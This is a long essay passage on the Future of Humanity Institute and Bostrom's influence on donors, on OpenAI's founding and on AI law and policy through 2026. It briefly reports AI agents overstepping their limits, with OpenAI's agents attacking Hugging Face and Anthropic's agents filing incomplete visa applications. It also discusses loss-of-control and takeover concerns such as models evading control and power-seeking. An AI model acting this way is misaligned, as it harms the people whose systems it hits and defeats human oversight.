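### How Open Philanthropy changed its mind

Few donors have explained their thinking as fully as Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who then led Open Philanthropy. In 2007 he met people who told him about Yudkowsky's ideas. He found the ideas fascinating but did not recommend giving money to Yudkowsky's organisation, now called MIRI. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written in September 2016, he recalls that MIRI's lack of support from relevant experts had seemed the most important fact about it. He assumed that computer scientists had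 a good counterargument and weren't bothering to state it.

By 2012 he thought he knew the counterargument. MIRI seemed to assume that advanced AI would be an agent acting on its own goals, whereas he expected something more like a tool. A mapping program, for instance, can show the best route without wanting anyone to drive there.

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the danger or afraid of looking unserious, but seemed to have no concrete reasons for dismissing it. Open Philanthropy began a brief investigation in January 2014. That June, before *Superintelligence* came out, Karnofsky wrote that the lack of work on the problem was probably a mistake and that he hoped to make the problem a priority.

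He then calls the publication of *Superintelligence* and the reaction to it his "most dramatic update". He had skimmed the book before its release and found its message very similar to MIRI's, though more clearly and carefully stated. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead, Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem, and friends in the field said many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He found the published criticisms unconvincing, and nobody used his own argument about tools. The Puerto Rico conference strengthened his impression that the hidden counterargument did not exist.

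Karnofsky already knew the book's arguments, and he changed his mind mainly because of how experts responded to them. This is a reasonable way for an outsider to judge a technical dispute, but researchers who thought the book silly had little reason to spend weeks refuting it. In 2019, after Open Philanthropy had made its choice, Drexler made a serious argument that resembled Karnofsky's own, proposing that superintelligence could take the form of services with limited tasks.

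Karnofsky also gives reasons unrelated to Bostrom. Progress in deep learning and reinforcement learning suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that it might be very hard to see how an AI reached its decisions. He had also come to trust the community around effective altruism more, a movement that tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible. Many of its members were worried about AI.

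In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2016, Karnofsky made a less dramatic case for giving money than *Superintelligence* had. He gave at least a 10 per cent chance that within 20 years AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution had, which would not require a superintelligence. He thought a catastrophic accident was fairly unlikely if people took precautions, but the stakes were high and few funders were interested. He was also concerned that governments or terrorists would misuse AI. The grants could therefore be justified even if Bostrom's scenario was wrong in many details.

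### Why OpenAI began

Altman proposed what became OpenAI in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, three months after praising the book. The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects documents that became public mainly because Musk later sued the company. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first.

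In June he suggested building the first general AI and using it to give individuals more power. He called this the distributed version of the future and thought it was the safest. A foundation would own the technology, and he proposed starting with a governing group of five: Musk, Gates, Moskovitz, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and himself. Although the plan was meant to spread power, these five wealthy men would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world whenever that was unclear.

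The drafts for OpenAI's public announcement that December also promised to keep the power of AI from becoming concentrated. They are weaker evidence of motive, since Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented staff. His private messages are stronger evidence. In February 2016 he told Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that DeepMind was causing him extreme stress and that it would be very bad if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later, he wrote in reply to a journalist's question that he and the others had created OpenAI because no single company or person should control AI.

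Musk's phrase about one mind is close to Bostrom's idea of a singleton. Altman's remark about Google could express the same fear or ordinary rivalry. PC Gamer asks whether the founders distrusted DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, or would have objected to Google controlling such a machine no matter who ran the project.

OpenAI's founders were at least familiar with the arguments about a rapid takeoff. On 2 January 2016 Hassabis warned Musk by email that giving AI software away would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse, and he linked to an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. The earlier collection of emails omits the sender's name, but a trial document in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) shows that it was Hassabis. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, summarised the essay's concern that if a "hard takeoff" occurred and a safe AI was harder to build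 than an unsafe one, openness would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI, and Musk answered "Yup".

This exchange is good evidence that a debate FHI had helped to start reached the founders within weeks of OpenAI's launch, but it is weaker evidence of the book's own influence. The founders knew the argument from a blog post, "hard takeoff" is an older term that Bostrom did not use for his three speeds, and they never mention him in their collected emails up to September 2016.

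The remedy OpenAI's founders proposed also differed from Bostrom's. Brockman argued in March 2016 that many AI agents of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check. That works only if no agent gets far ahead of the others. Founding another laboratory also added a competitor. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, with enmity and the range of capabilities both set to 1 and no team knowing who is ahead, adding a third team raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent. Competition makes teams in the model careless whatever their intentions, which would weaken any reply from the founders that they would be more careful than DeepMind.

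The fear of a single ruler soon divided OpenAI too. In September 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk about the danger that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". The Tech Emails Files quotes a line in which he said that he and Brockman shared the concern. But he objected that Musk's own demands would give Musk that kind of control. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the start of the message, where Sutskever called the negotiations the highest-stakes conversation he and Brockman had ever taken part in.

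### What the 2026 trial added

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the non-profit mission for which he had given $38 million. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

According to Fortune (2026), Musk traced OpenAI's origin to Google co-founder Larry Page calling him a "specieist", someone who unfairly prefers his own species. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that he also told jurors he had wanted a non-profit because he worried about safety and did not want AI controlled only by companies like Google.

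Altman gave a similar account, but his concern was Musk. In testimony reported by Fortune (2026) on 12 May, he said that he and his colleagues had started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control AGI, however good their intentions. He recalled his co-founders asking Musk what would happen if he controlled OpenAI and then died. Musk, he said, had suggested that control might pass to his children.

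Musk and Altman both had reasons to present their motives as noble. Musk needed to show that OpenAI had betrayed a mission, and Altman needed to show that Musk had been a threat to it. The emails deserve more weight because the founders wrote them before the dispute. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) describes the motive more bluntly, as a desire to reach AGI before Google and Hassabis. The emails contain both a wish to win and a fear of what a rival would do if it won.

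On 18 May the nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed his claims. The jury never had to decide whether the founders had broken their original promises (Michigan Public, 2026).

### Who needed persuading

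Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the clearest case of a donor who was convinced of AI risk before *Superintelligence* came out. GiveWell discussed the subject with him in 2011, according to Coefficient Giving's report *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which predates Karnofsky's essay of the same name. Tallinn was a major donor to MIRI and later helped found both the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute. Thiel had also given money to MIRI years earlier.

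Altman is the founder whom the book is most likely to have influenced, since he praised it and proposed a laboratory within three months. But Google's purchase of DeepMind had already given him a reason to act, and in his emails he gave that reason and didn't cite Bostrom. Without the book, he and Musk would probably still have wanted a rival to Google. They might have said less about safety, though nobody can test this.

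Karnofsky is the strongest case because he recorded his opinions as they changed. Open Philanthropy was already moving towards AI in June 2014, so the book probably hastened its decision or made it more confident. FHI had also influenced Karnofsky earlier. The people he met in 2007 showed him Bostrom's argument that reducing existential risk was the most promising way to do good, and he enjoyed their posts on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that FHI had helped start in November 2006. The blog had far fewer readers than the book, but they included people who would later influence how a large foundation spent its money.

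### A few funders and a small circle

Most academic funders prefer subjects with established experts and prestigious journals. AI safety had neither in 2010, so it needed donors willing to ignore academic fashion. Karnofsky argued that foundations are well suited to such work because they can support a field for many years before it produces anything useful. FHI's history supports his argument. Its staff had to spend time on less relevant topics while it depended on ordinary grants, but they could choose their own topics with Open Philanthropy's unrestricted money.

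A small group of donors risks funding people who already agree with them. Karnofsky worried in 2016 that his foundation, Open Philanthropy, might be in an "echo chamber", with advisers and effective altruists reinforcing one another's belief that AI mattered. He noted that most organisations working on the problem had links to effective altruism, and that their staff had little contact with mainstream AI researchers. Daniel Dewey's career shows how small the circle was. He had worked at FHI and been an associate of MIRI, then helped run the Future of Life Institute's grant programme, and in 2015 Open Philanthropy hired him to survey the field.

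Karnofsky tried to correct for this. He asked 35 AI researchers for confidential conversations, looking especially for sceptics, and spoke with 25. He met fewer strong sceptics than he expected. But a few prominent researchers who might have been very sceptical declined to talk to him, and most of the 25 had not thought much about the subject.

A funder can also reward agreement without meaning to. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 researchers think AI could cause a catastrophe, and that half of them apply for a grant, while only 2 per cent of the other 900 do. Of the 68 applicants, 50, or 74 per cent, would already believe in the danger, so even a fair panel would mostly fund believers. Few people want to spend their careers on a problem they consider imaginary, so a funder who wants serious criticism may have to pay for it specifically.

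Critics outside the circle also objected to its influence on public debate. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, replied that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and promoted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters.

FHI's record does not suggest that its donors punished dissent. The institute published Drexler's attack on the idea of AI as a unified agent a year after the £13.3 million grant, and Garfinkel criticised the classic arguments while he worked there. Open Philanthropy also funded research on biological risks and other subjects unrelated to Bostrom's theories of AI. The narrower criticism is harder to answer, because Drexler and Garfinkel both thought AI deserved a great deal of attention, and there is little sign that the early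 donors paid anyone to argue otherwise.

In 2025 and 2026, a few foundations no longer dominated the subject. AI companies employed many safety researchers, and Britain's AI Security Institute funded work on alignment. The Future of Life Institute had an endowment of $665.8 million in 2021, after a huge gift of cryptocurrency. Its March 2026 declaration, which called for a ban on superintelligence until developers could prove it safe, had the support of the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders, neither of which owes much to FHI.

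Groups that refuse money from AI companies probably still depend on a small number of donors, so the old criticism applies to them. A foundation that dislikes a researcher's conclusions can decline to renew a grant. Researchers inside the companies face a different pressure, because their employer may lose billions if it accepts their conclusion that its best product is too dangerous to release. Bloomberg reported during the trial that OpenAI's valuation was approaching $1 trillion and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The early donors and the companies are also more closely linked than they appear. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

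## How the question reached governments

Governments first learned of FHI's ideas through expert advice. In 2014, the year *Superintelligence* came out, Nick Beckstead and the philosopher Toby Ord, both then at FHI, wrote a chapter on existential risk from emerging technologies for the annual report of Mark Walport, the British government's chief scientific adviser. The report covered innovation in general, and the chapter takes up six pages in a volume of evidence and case studies. Its inclusion shows that Walport thought the topic respectable, but it isn't evidence that any minister acted on it.

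On 7 October 2015 Bostrom spoke about AI and international security at a side event at the United Nations. Sandberg writes that the UN invited Bostrom to address the 70th General Assembly, but the talk was not part of the debate where national leaders give their speeches.

Sandberg also lists eight people from FHI whom the British Parliament invited to present, including Bostrom, Ord and Dafoe. At least two of the eight, Gregory Lewis and Cassidy Nelson, worked mainly on biological risks, so the list overstates how much Parliament heard about AI. Dafoe also spoke to the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence, and a photograph in Sandberg's history shows Bostrom talking to Dragoș Tudorache, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through that parliament. These contacts are good evidence that FHI had access to politicians, but Sandberg gives no example of influence on the AI Act,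 such as a passage that came from FHI or an official who credited the institute with one.

### From the machine to its makers

FHI launched its Governance of AI Program in 2017, under Dafoe, because its staff had come to think that solving the control problem might not be enough. A company that knew how to build a safe AI could still skip the precautions to beat a rival.

Much of *Superintelligence* is about what a superintelligent machine would do and how its makers could prevent it from doing harm. Dafoe's group asked how companies and states would behave in the years before such a machine existed, and what rules or agreements might make them behave better. Armstrong and colleagues had already taken a step in this direction with their racing model, which contains only teams deciding how careful to be. Historians, lawyers and political scientists could work on these questions with evidence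 they already had, without first settling whether a superintelligence would seek power.

Dafoe and Waqar Zaidi studied the failure of the Baruch Plan for lessons about AI. According to Sandberg, Jeffrey Ding's 2018 report on China's AI capabilities corrected several common misconceptions about US-China competition. Such corrections matter because a government that overestimates its rival may cut corners in a race it is already winning. The group also worked with Shahar Avin, a researcher at the Cambridge centre, on a strategy game in which players explore how a contest over AI might unfold.

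Brundage, who had reviewed *Superintelligence* in 2015, was the lead author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report that grew out of an FHI workshop. His co-authors included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic. The report covered threats over about the next five years, including attacks on computer systems, physical attacks (with drones, for instance), and the use of AI for propaganda and surveillance. All of these involved people misusing AI, so a minister could take the report seriously without believing in superintelligence. The subject was unusual for FHI, which, Sandberg notes, concentrated mainly on dangers that arise from AI systems without human malice.

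### Sharing a windfall

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits for the common good if those profits became enormous. For example, a company might promise 20 per cent of any annual profit above 1 per cent of world output, a threshold of $1.2 trillion if world output is $120 trillion.

| Annual profit | Amount above the threshold | Payment | Payment per person, for 8 billion people |
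|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | None | None | None |
| $2 trillion | $0.8 trillion | $160 billion | $20 |
| $12 trillion | $10.8 trillion | $2.16 trillion | $270 |

The rates are invented, but they show why a company might sign. No company has ever made close to $1.2 trillion in profit in a year, so the promise costs almost nothing at first. The companies also don't know which of them will win, and each might prefer that the winner have to share. A company already earning trillions would be much harder to persuade.

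Sharing the prize could also make a race less dangerous by reducing the enmity that makes teams careless in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. But the effect on enmity could be small, because a payment of $20 to everyone on Earth would do little to compensate the losing company's shareholders.

The larger weakness is that the clause would be hard to enforce. A company could keep its profits below the threshold by spending the money on more data centres, and if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, no court could make it pay. The clause therefore suits a world in which AI makes one company extremely rich but leaves governments in charge, a milder outcome than the one Bostrom feared most.

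### A pandemic and a prime minister

Ord's *The Precipice*, the first book on existential risk for a wide audience, came out in March 2020, about two weeks before Britain's first lockdown. The pandemic made officials more interested in extreme risks. Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office on existential risk and future generations, and several of FHI's junior researchers went on secondment to government to advise on technology policy.

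In 2021 FHI staff co-wrote *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain could become more resilient to extreme risks. The Paymaster General, a government minister, mentioned it favourably in a speech. That September the prime minister, Boris Johnson, quoted Ord at the UN General Assembly as saying that humanity is just old enough to get into serious trouble. Johnson was arguing for action on climate change, so the quotation is evidence that FHI's way of talking about humanity's future had reached the top of the British government, but not that its concern about AI had.

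Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, raised that concern two years later. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), he told the General Assembly in September 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He used the wording of a statement published that May by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, and signed by the heads of several leading AI companies. ChatGPT had been released between Johnson's speech and Dowden's, and it probably did more than FHI to prompt Dowden's warning.

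### What the laws cover

Druzin and his co-authors, who teach law in Hong Kong, argue that governments already have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which governments should not postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain. They cite Bostrom and discuss many of the same ideas, including an intelligence explosion and why people might be unable to unplug a dangerous machine.

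They claim only that the risk is not zero. Their premise is therefore easy to accept, but their conclusion is hard to apply, because many technologies carry some tiny chance of catastrophe and a government can't take strong measures against all of them. They also acknowledge that lawyers still disagree about exactly what the precautionary principle requires.

Druzin and colleagues complained that existing rules dealt with matters such as privacy and consumer safety, and that the EU's AI Act did not directly confront extinction. The Act does require that people be able to stop certain high-risk systems, and its preamble mentions models that copy themselves or escape human control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. It is much more explicit, naming loss of control as one of four risks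 that makers of the most advanced models should assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It lists deception, power-seeking and self-improvement among the possible causes of loss of control, and all three play a large part in Bostrom's argument.

American states have moved in the same direction. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic harm from future AI models, but a year later he signed a narrower one, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the causes it lists include a model evading its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In the version the legislature passed in June 2025, a model acting without a user's request could count as a safety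 incident.

In these rules, legislators have taken up Bostrom's worry about control without his most extreme assumptions about speed and power, a fast takeoff and a singleton. California normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's limit is 72 hours. A takeoff lasting minutes or days could be over before the report was due. The deadlines make sense if dangerous behaviour first appears in weaker systems, as Garfinkel expected, and officials have months or years to learn from it. Fines likewise work only while the government has power over the company and the company has power over its AI.

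### "Super intelligence" by executive order

In the United States, by contrast, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025. He reversed himself in June 2026 by signing an order that set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models before their release, as PPC Land's *trump signs ai order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes.

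On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in US law. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises that definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives.

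A program that recommends films fits that definition, though it is nowhere near superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. The legal definition sets no level of performance. It also starts from objectives that people have already defined, and the difficulty of defining them properly is a large part of Bostrom's control problem. In the order's introduction, Trump comes a little closer to Bostrom's meaning when he claims that the most advanced systems go far beyond what the founders of AI envisioned. But he presents them as tools that amplify human ingenuity, and the introduction contains no hint of danger.

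The reasons for the change had little to do with Bostrom either. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, Trump told the UN General Assembly a week earlier that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". Hindustan Times reports that he also wanted to improve its image, when 71 per cent of people in one poll wanted stricter limits on AI and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. AI companies had already made "superintelligence" sound attractive. Meta, for instance, named a division Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Bostrom's book used the word for something that was both an enormous danger and an enormous opportunity, while Trump used it only for the opportunity.

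The name could still have practical effects. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that only Congress can change the statute, and that a broader or narrower definition could change which products existing laws cover. If Congress replaced the current definition with one like Bostrom's, laws about AI might stop applying to most of the software they now regulate.

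Trump announced on the day of the deadline that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. A binding rule would probably require a formal procedure and might violate the constitutional right to free speech, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

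### Self-policing and a task force

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports. The one-page document sets out four layers of oversight:

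1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the results and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.

The promise about hacking was timely because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. But the accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. A company can therefore choose its own auditor and, to a large extent, the testing method. Arnold & Porter expect that such promises can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign, so the commitments may still carry some legal weight.

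The accord's layers resemble the "three lines of defence" that Ord, then at FHI, proposed in 2021 for the British government's management of risk. The resemblance is poor evidence of FHI's influence, because banks had organised their controls in much the same way for years.

Trump's remarks at the event, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, were closer to Bostrom than the accord was. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said, and there would probably be no second place. Trump was using an idea much like Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage to argue for racing faster, whereas Bostrom had used it to warn against a careless race. Under the racing model, a government that believes in a single winner may make a race more dangerous even if it is wrong.

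The United States and China agreed in late September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. The talks could reduce mistrust between the two countries. The US government calls them a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls them an AI dialogue. The American name doesn't mean they are about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend how to oversee the technology. Clayton's priority is a system for reporting incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said, rejecting the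 idea that a system's autonomy excuses its maker.

Clayton's view treats AI as a product like any other and gives companies a reason to be careful. Liability can deter a company from releasing an agent that breaks into websites, but after a catastrophe that nobody survives, there would be no one left to hold responsible or to compensate. So Bostrom would have to rely on rules that apply before a company builds or runs a dangerous system.

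### Calls to slow down

Several people close to the industry asked for rules of this kind in 2026. In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself. Trump disagreed and said later that month that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

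The AI Futures Project went further and proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors want the United States and China to agree on a slowdown that each can verify. Companies in several countries would then approach superintelligence gradually and disclose nearly everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Vice President JD Vance had read the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, but Kokotajlo conceded that the audience for the new plan was "probably not going to listen".

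Larsen wants the development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Under this plan, governments could choose the speed of takeoff, which *Superintelligence* mostly treats as something to predict. The plan would also make a singleton less likely, because no company or country would be far ahead. But it has to work before AI research speeds up dramatically, while inspectors still have time to catch cheating.

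Public opinion favours caution. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polls in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. About 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly, and 2 per cent too slowly. Wiblin hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which has long encouraged people to work on AI risk, so his title is not neutral, but the gap between 67 and 2 per cent is too wide for wording alone to explain.

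Turning this opinion into law will be difficult. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November 2026 midterm elections. If they all voted for an AI bill, they would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, or 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican House members to override a veto by Trump. Wiblin thinks it would be hard to get that many votes for a strong bill, though narrower measures might pass, such as protecting whistleblowers or requiring companies to secure their models against theft. Mandatory incident reporting may have the best chance, because Clayton's task force is considering it too.

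## Why the institute closed and where its people and ideas went

FHI closed in 2024 with much of its largest grant unspent, so lack of money does not explain the closure. In 2020, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which the institute belonged, had stopped it from hiring or raising funds. The staff then shrank, and the faculty eventually let the last contracts run out. The faculty's reasons are not well documented.

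### From freeze to closure

The hiring freeze began in late 2020 and shocked the institute, according to Ough (2025) in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of his book about people who try to prevent catastrophes. The faculty sometimes relaxed the freeze after negotiation. The governance team left Oxford in 2021, and Sandberg says it did so to escape the faculty's restrictions. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned that August. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior administrative posts, left in June 2022, and the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. When Singh left, FHI had no more staff than in 2017.

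In January 2023 an old email of Bostrom's about race became public, and the university suspended him while it investigated. It cleared him in August. Late that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, heard about the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who asked him to return his computer. The institute closed on 16 April.

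Looking for a way out, senior staff had discussed hiring a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, and leaving the university altogether. But they were reluctant to give up the connection with Oxford. Some suspected the philosophers of sabotaging the move to physics, though Ough offers no evidence beyond their suspicion. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020.

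### Bureaucracy and bad relations

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Oxford's statement, which Ough prints in full, gives no specific reason. The university wrote that it regularly reviews how it organises research, that it had decided to close FHI after such a review, and that it recognised the institute's contribution. Bostrom says the university told him privately that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

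The institute's staff had a joke unit of work called the Oxford, equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. At three minutes an email, that is about 15 hours. Some delays had more serious effects. Jan Kulveit, later the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, ran a COVID-19 forecasting project at FHI and wanted to extend it to the whole world before a second wave. A donor offered to pay, but accepting the money and hiring outside programmers through the university proved too difficult, and the expansion never happened.

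The faculty had grievances too. FHI staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without risk assessments. They once forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a guest, so the faculty kept paying the bill. These were small things, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's former administrator, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". FHI had also grown larger than the faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, said that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. At one point the institute asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which staff say went down badly.

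Sandberg accepts that FHI was partly to blame. He writes that it put too little effort into university politics, misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. In his resignation letter, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty, and Bostrom thinks this set the institute back by about a year. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that Bostrom led autocratically and ignored signs of trouble. She thinks stubbornness can be useful in a philosopher but not in someone running an institute in a political environment.

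These admissions are more convincing than the staff's theories about the faculty's motives, because Sandberg and Cotton-Barratt both admired the institute. The faculty's side is largely missing. Several staff members say relations got worse after Chris Timpson became faculty chair in 2018, but he declined to comment. The Global Priorities Institute, which belonged to the same faculty and also had close links to effective altruism, was still open in November 2024. It was more conventional academically, which suggests that the faculty objected more to how FHI worked than to what it studied. But a single comparison is weak evidence, particularly as FHI's director had also been under investigation.

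In 2019, FHI's staff listed possible threats to the institute in a shared document that was never made public. Many of them anticipated administrative obstacles, including a hiring freeze. Another possible threat on the list was that too much of FHI's research stayed in private documents and had little effect.

### The email and the critics

Bostrom sent the email in 1996, when he was 23, to a discussion list for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to improve human bodies and minds. In a conversation about offensive ways of speaking, he wrote in crude terms that he believed Black people were less intelligent than white people. He also used a racist slur to show how he expected others to hear the claim. He says he apologised within 24 hours.

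In January 2023 Bostrom learned that Émile Torres was likely to publish the email. Torres had once supported longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, but had become a critic of it. Bostrom published the email himself, with an apology in which he called it disgusting. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care sometimes caused differences in cognitive ability, but that he was no expert on whether genes contributed. Some of FHI's staff disapproved of the apology. Torres and other critics took both the email and the apology as evidence that longtermism was a form of eugenics.

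The university concluded in August 2023 that Bostrom was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. By then his suspension had harmed FHI. Bostrom could not contact his colleagues for about seven months, and the university refused to discuss the institute's future with them because that was a matter for the director.

Press coverage of the closure often focused on these controversies. The student newspaper Cherwell ran the headline *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, but its article also reported Bostrom's complaint about "pressure to conform". Biopolitical Times' *End of the Future of Humanity* described effective altruism, longtermism, genetic enhancement and transhumanism as "an interlocking bouquet of pernicious ideologies". The Guardian's headline called Bostrom an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher", which Ough thought gave too much weight to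 one donation.

Such objections show why people might have welcomed the closure, but they are poor evidence of why the faculty acted. The freeze began more than two years before the email became public. It also began before the late-2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency business run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist whose fraud embarrassed the movement. Neither scandal can have caused the freeze, though either could have made the faculty less willing to renew contracts in 2023. When Bostrom asked whether the email had influenced the decision, the university said it had not, but it had just cleared him and so had reason to deny any influence whether or not there was some.

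### Where the staff went

The Centre for the Governance of AI was already independent, so the closure did not interrupt its work. Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford with no connection to the university, is the closest thing to a reunion of FHI staff. By 2025 Toby Ord and Fin Moorhouse, both formerly of FHI, worked there with William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism. Forethought studies the transition to superintelligence, including the risk that people will use AI to seize power.

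Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm, where he could keep working on the physical limits of what civilisations can achieve. Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to develop safe AI, and Drexler continued to work on AI strategy. Jan Leike spent time at FHI before he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. He later led alignment research at OpenAI, and by late 2024 he had moved to Anthropic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the author of *Situational Awareness*, had interned at FHI, where he studied how economic growth affects existential risk.

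Ough writes that dozens of former staff now work in AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. He names hardly anyone in government, so that part of the claim is hard to check. Some of the old group were still in touch in 2026, when Bostrom thanked Cotton-Barratt, Moorhouse, Ord and Sandberg for comments on a paper.

Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with entirely new staff and more emphasis on classical philosophy. In its statement on the closure, the university had said that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue FHI's work.

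FHI's freedom to move between subjects has been harder to replace. Its researchers could work on AI one month and on alien life the next, with Oxford's prestige and colleagues from other disciplines in the same building. Sandberg's new institute offers some of this variety, but without Oxford's name or most of his old colleagues. Ough names no successor to the Research Scholars Programme. Someone proposed an "FHI of the West" in Berkeley, but one former member told Sandberg that copying the organisation would not work without the right people and intellectual culture. Bostrom said he had had enough of academia.

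### Shares in superintelligence

Bostrom's next book, *Deep Utopia* (2024), describes a world in which the development of superintelligence has gone well. He told Ough that there had been "no fundamental shift in my thinking", though some readers assumed he had become more optimistic. In 2014, he said, exploring the risks had seemed urgent, while a detailed picture of the benefits could wait.

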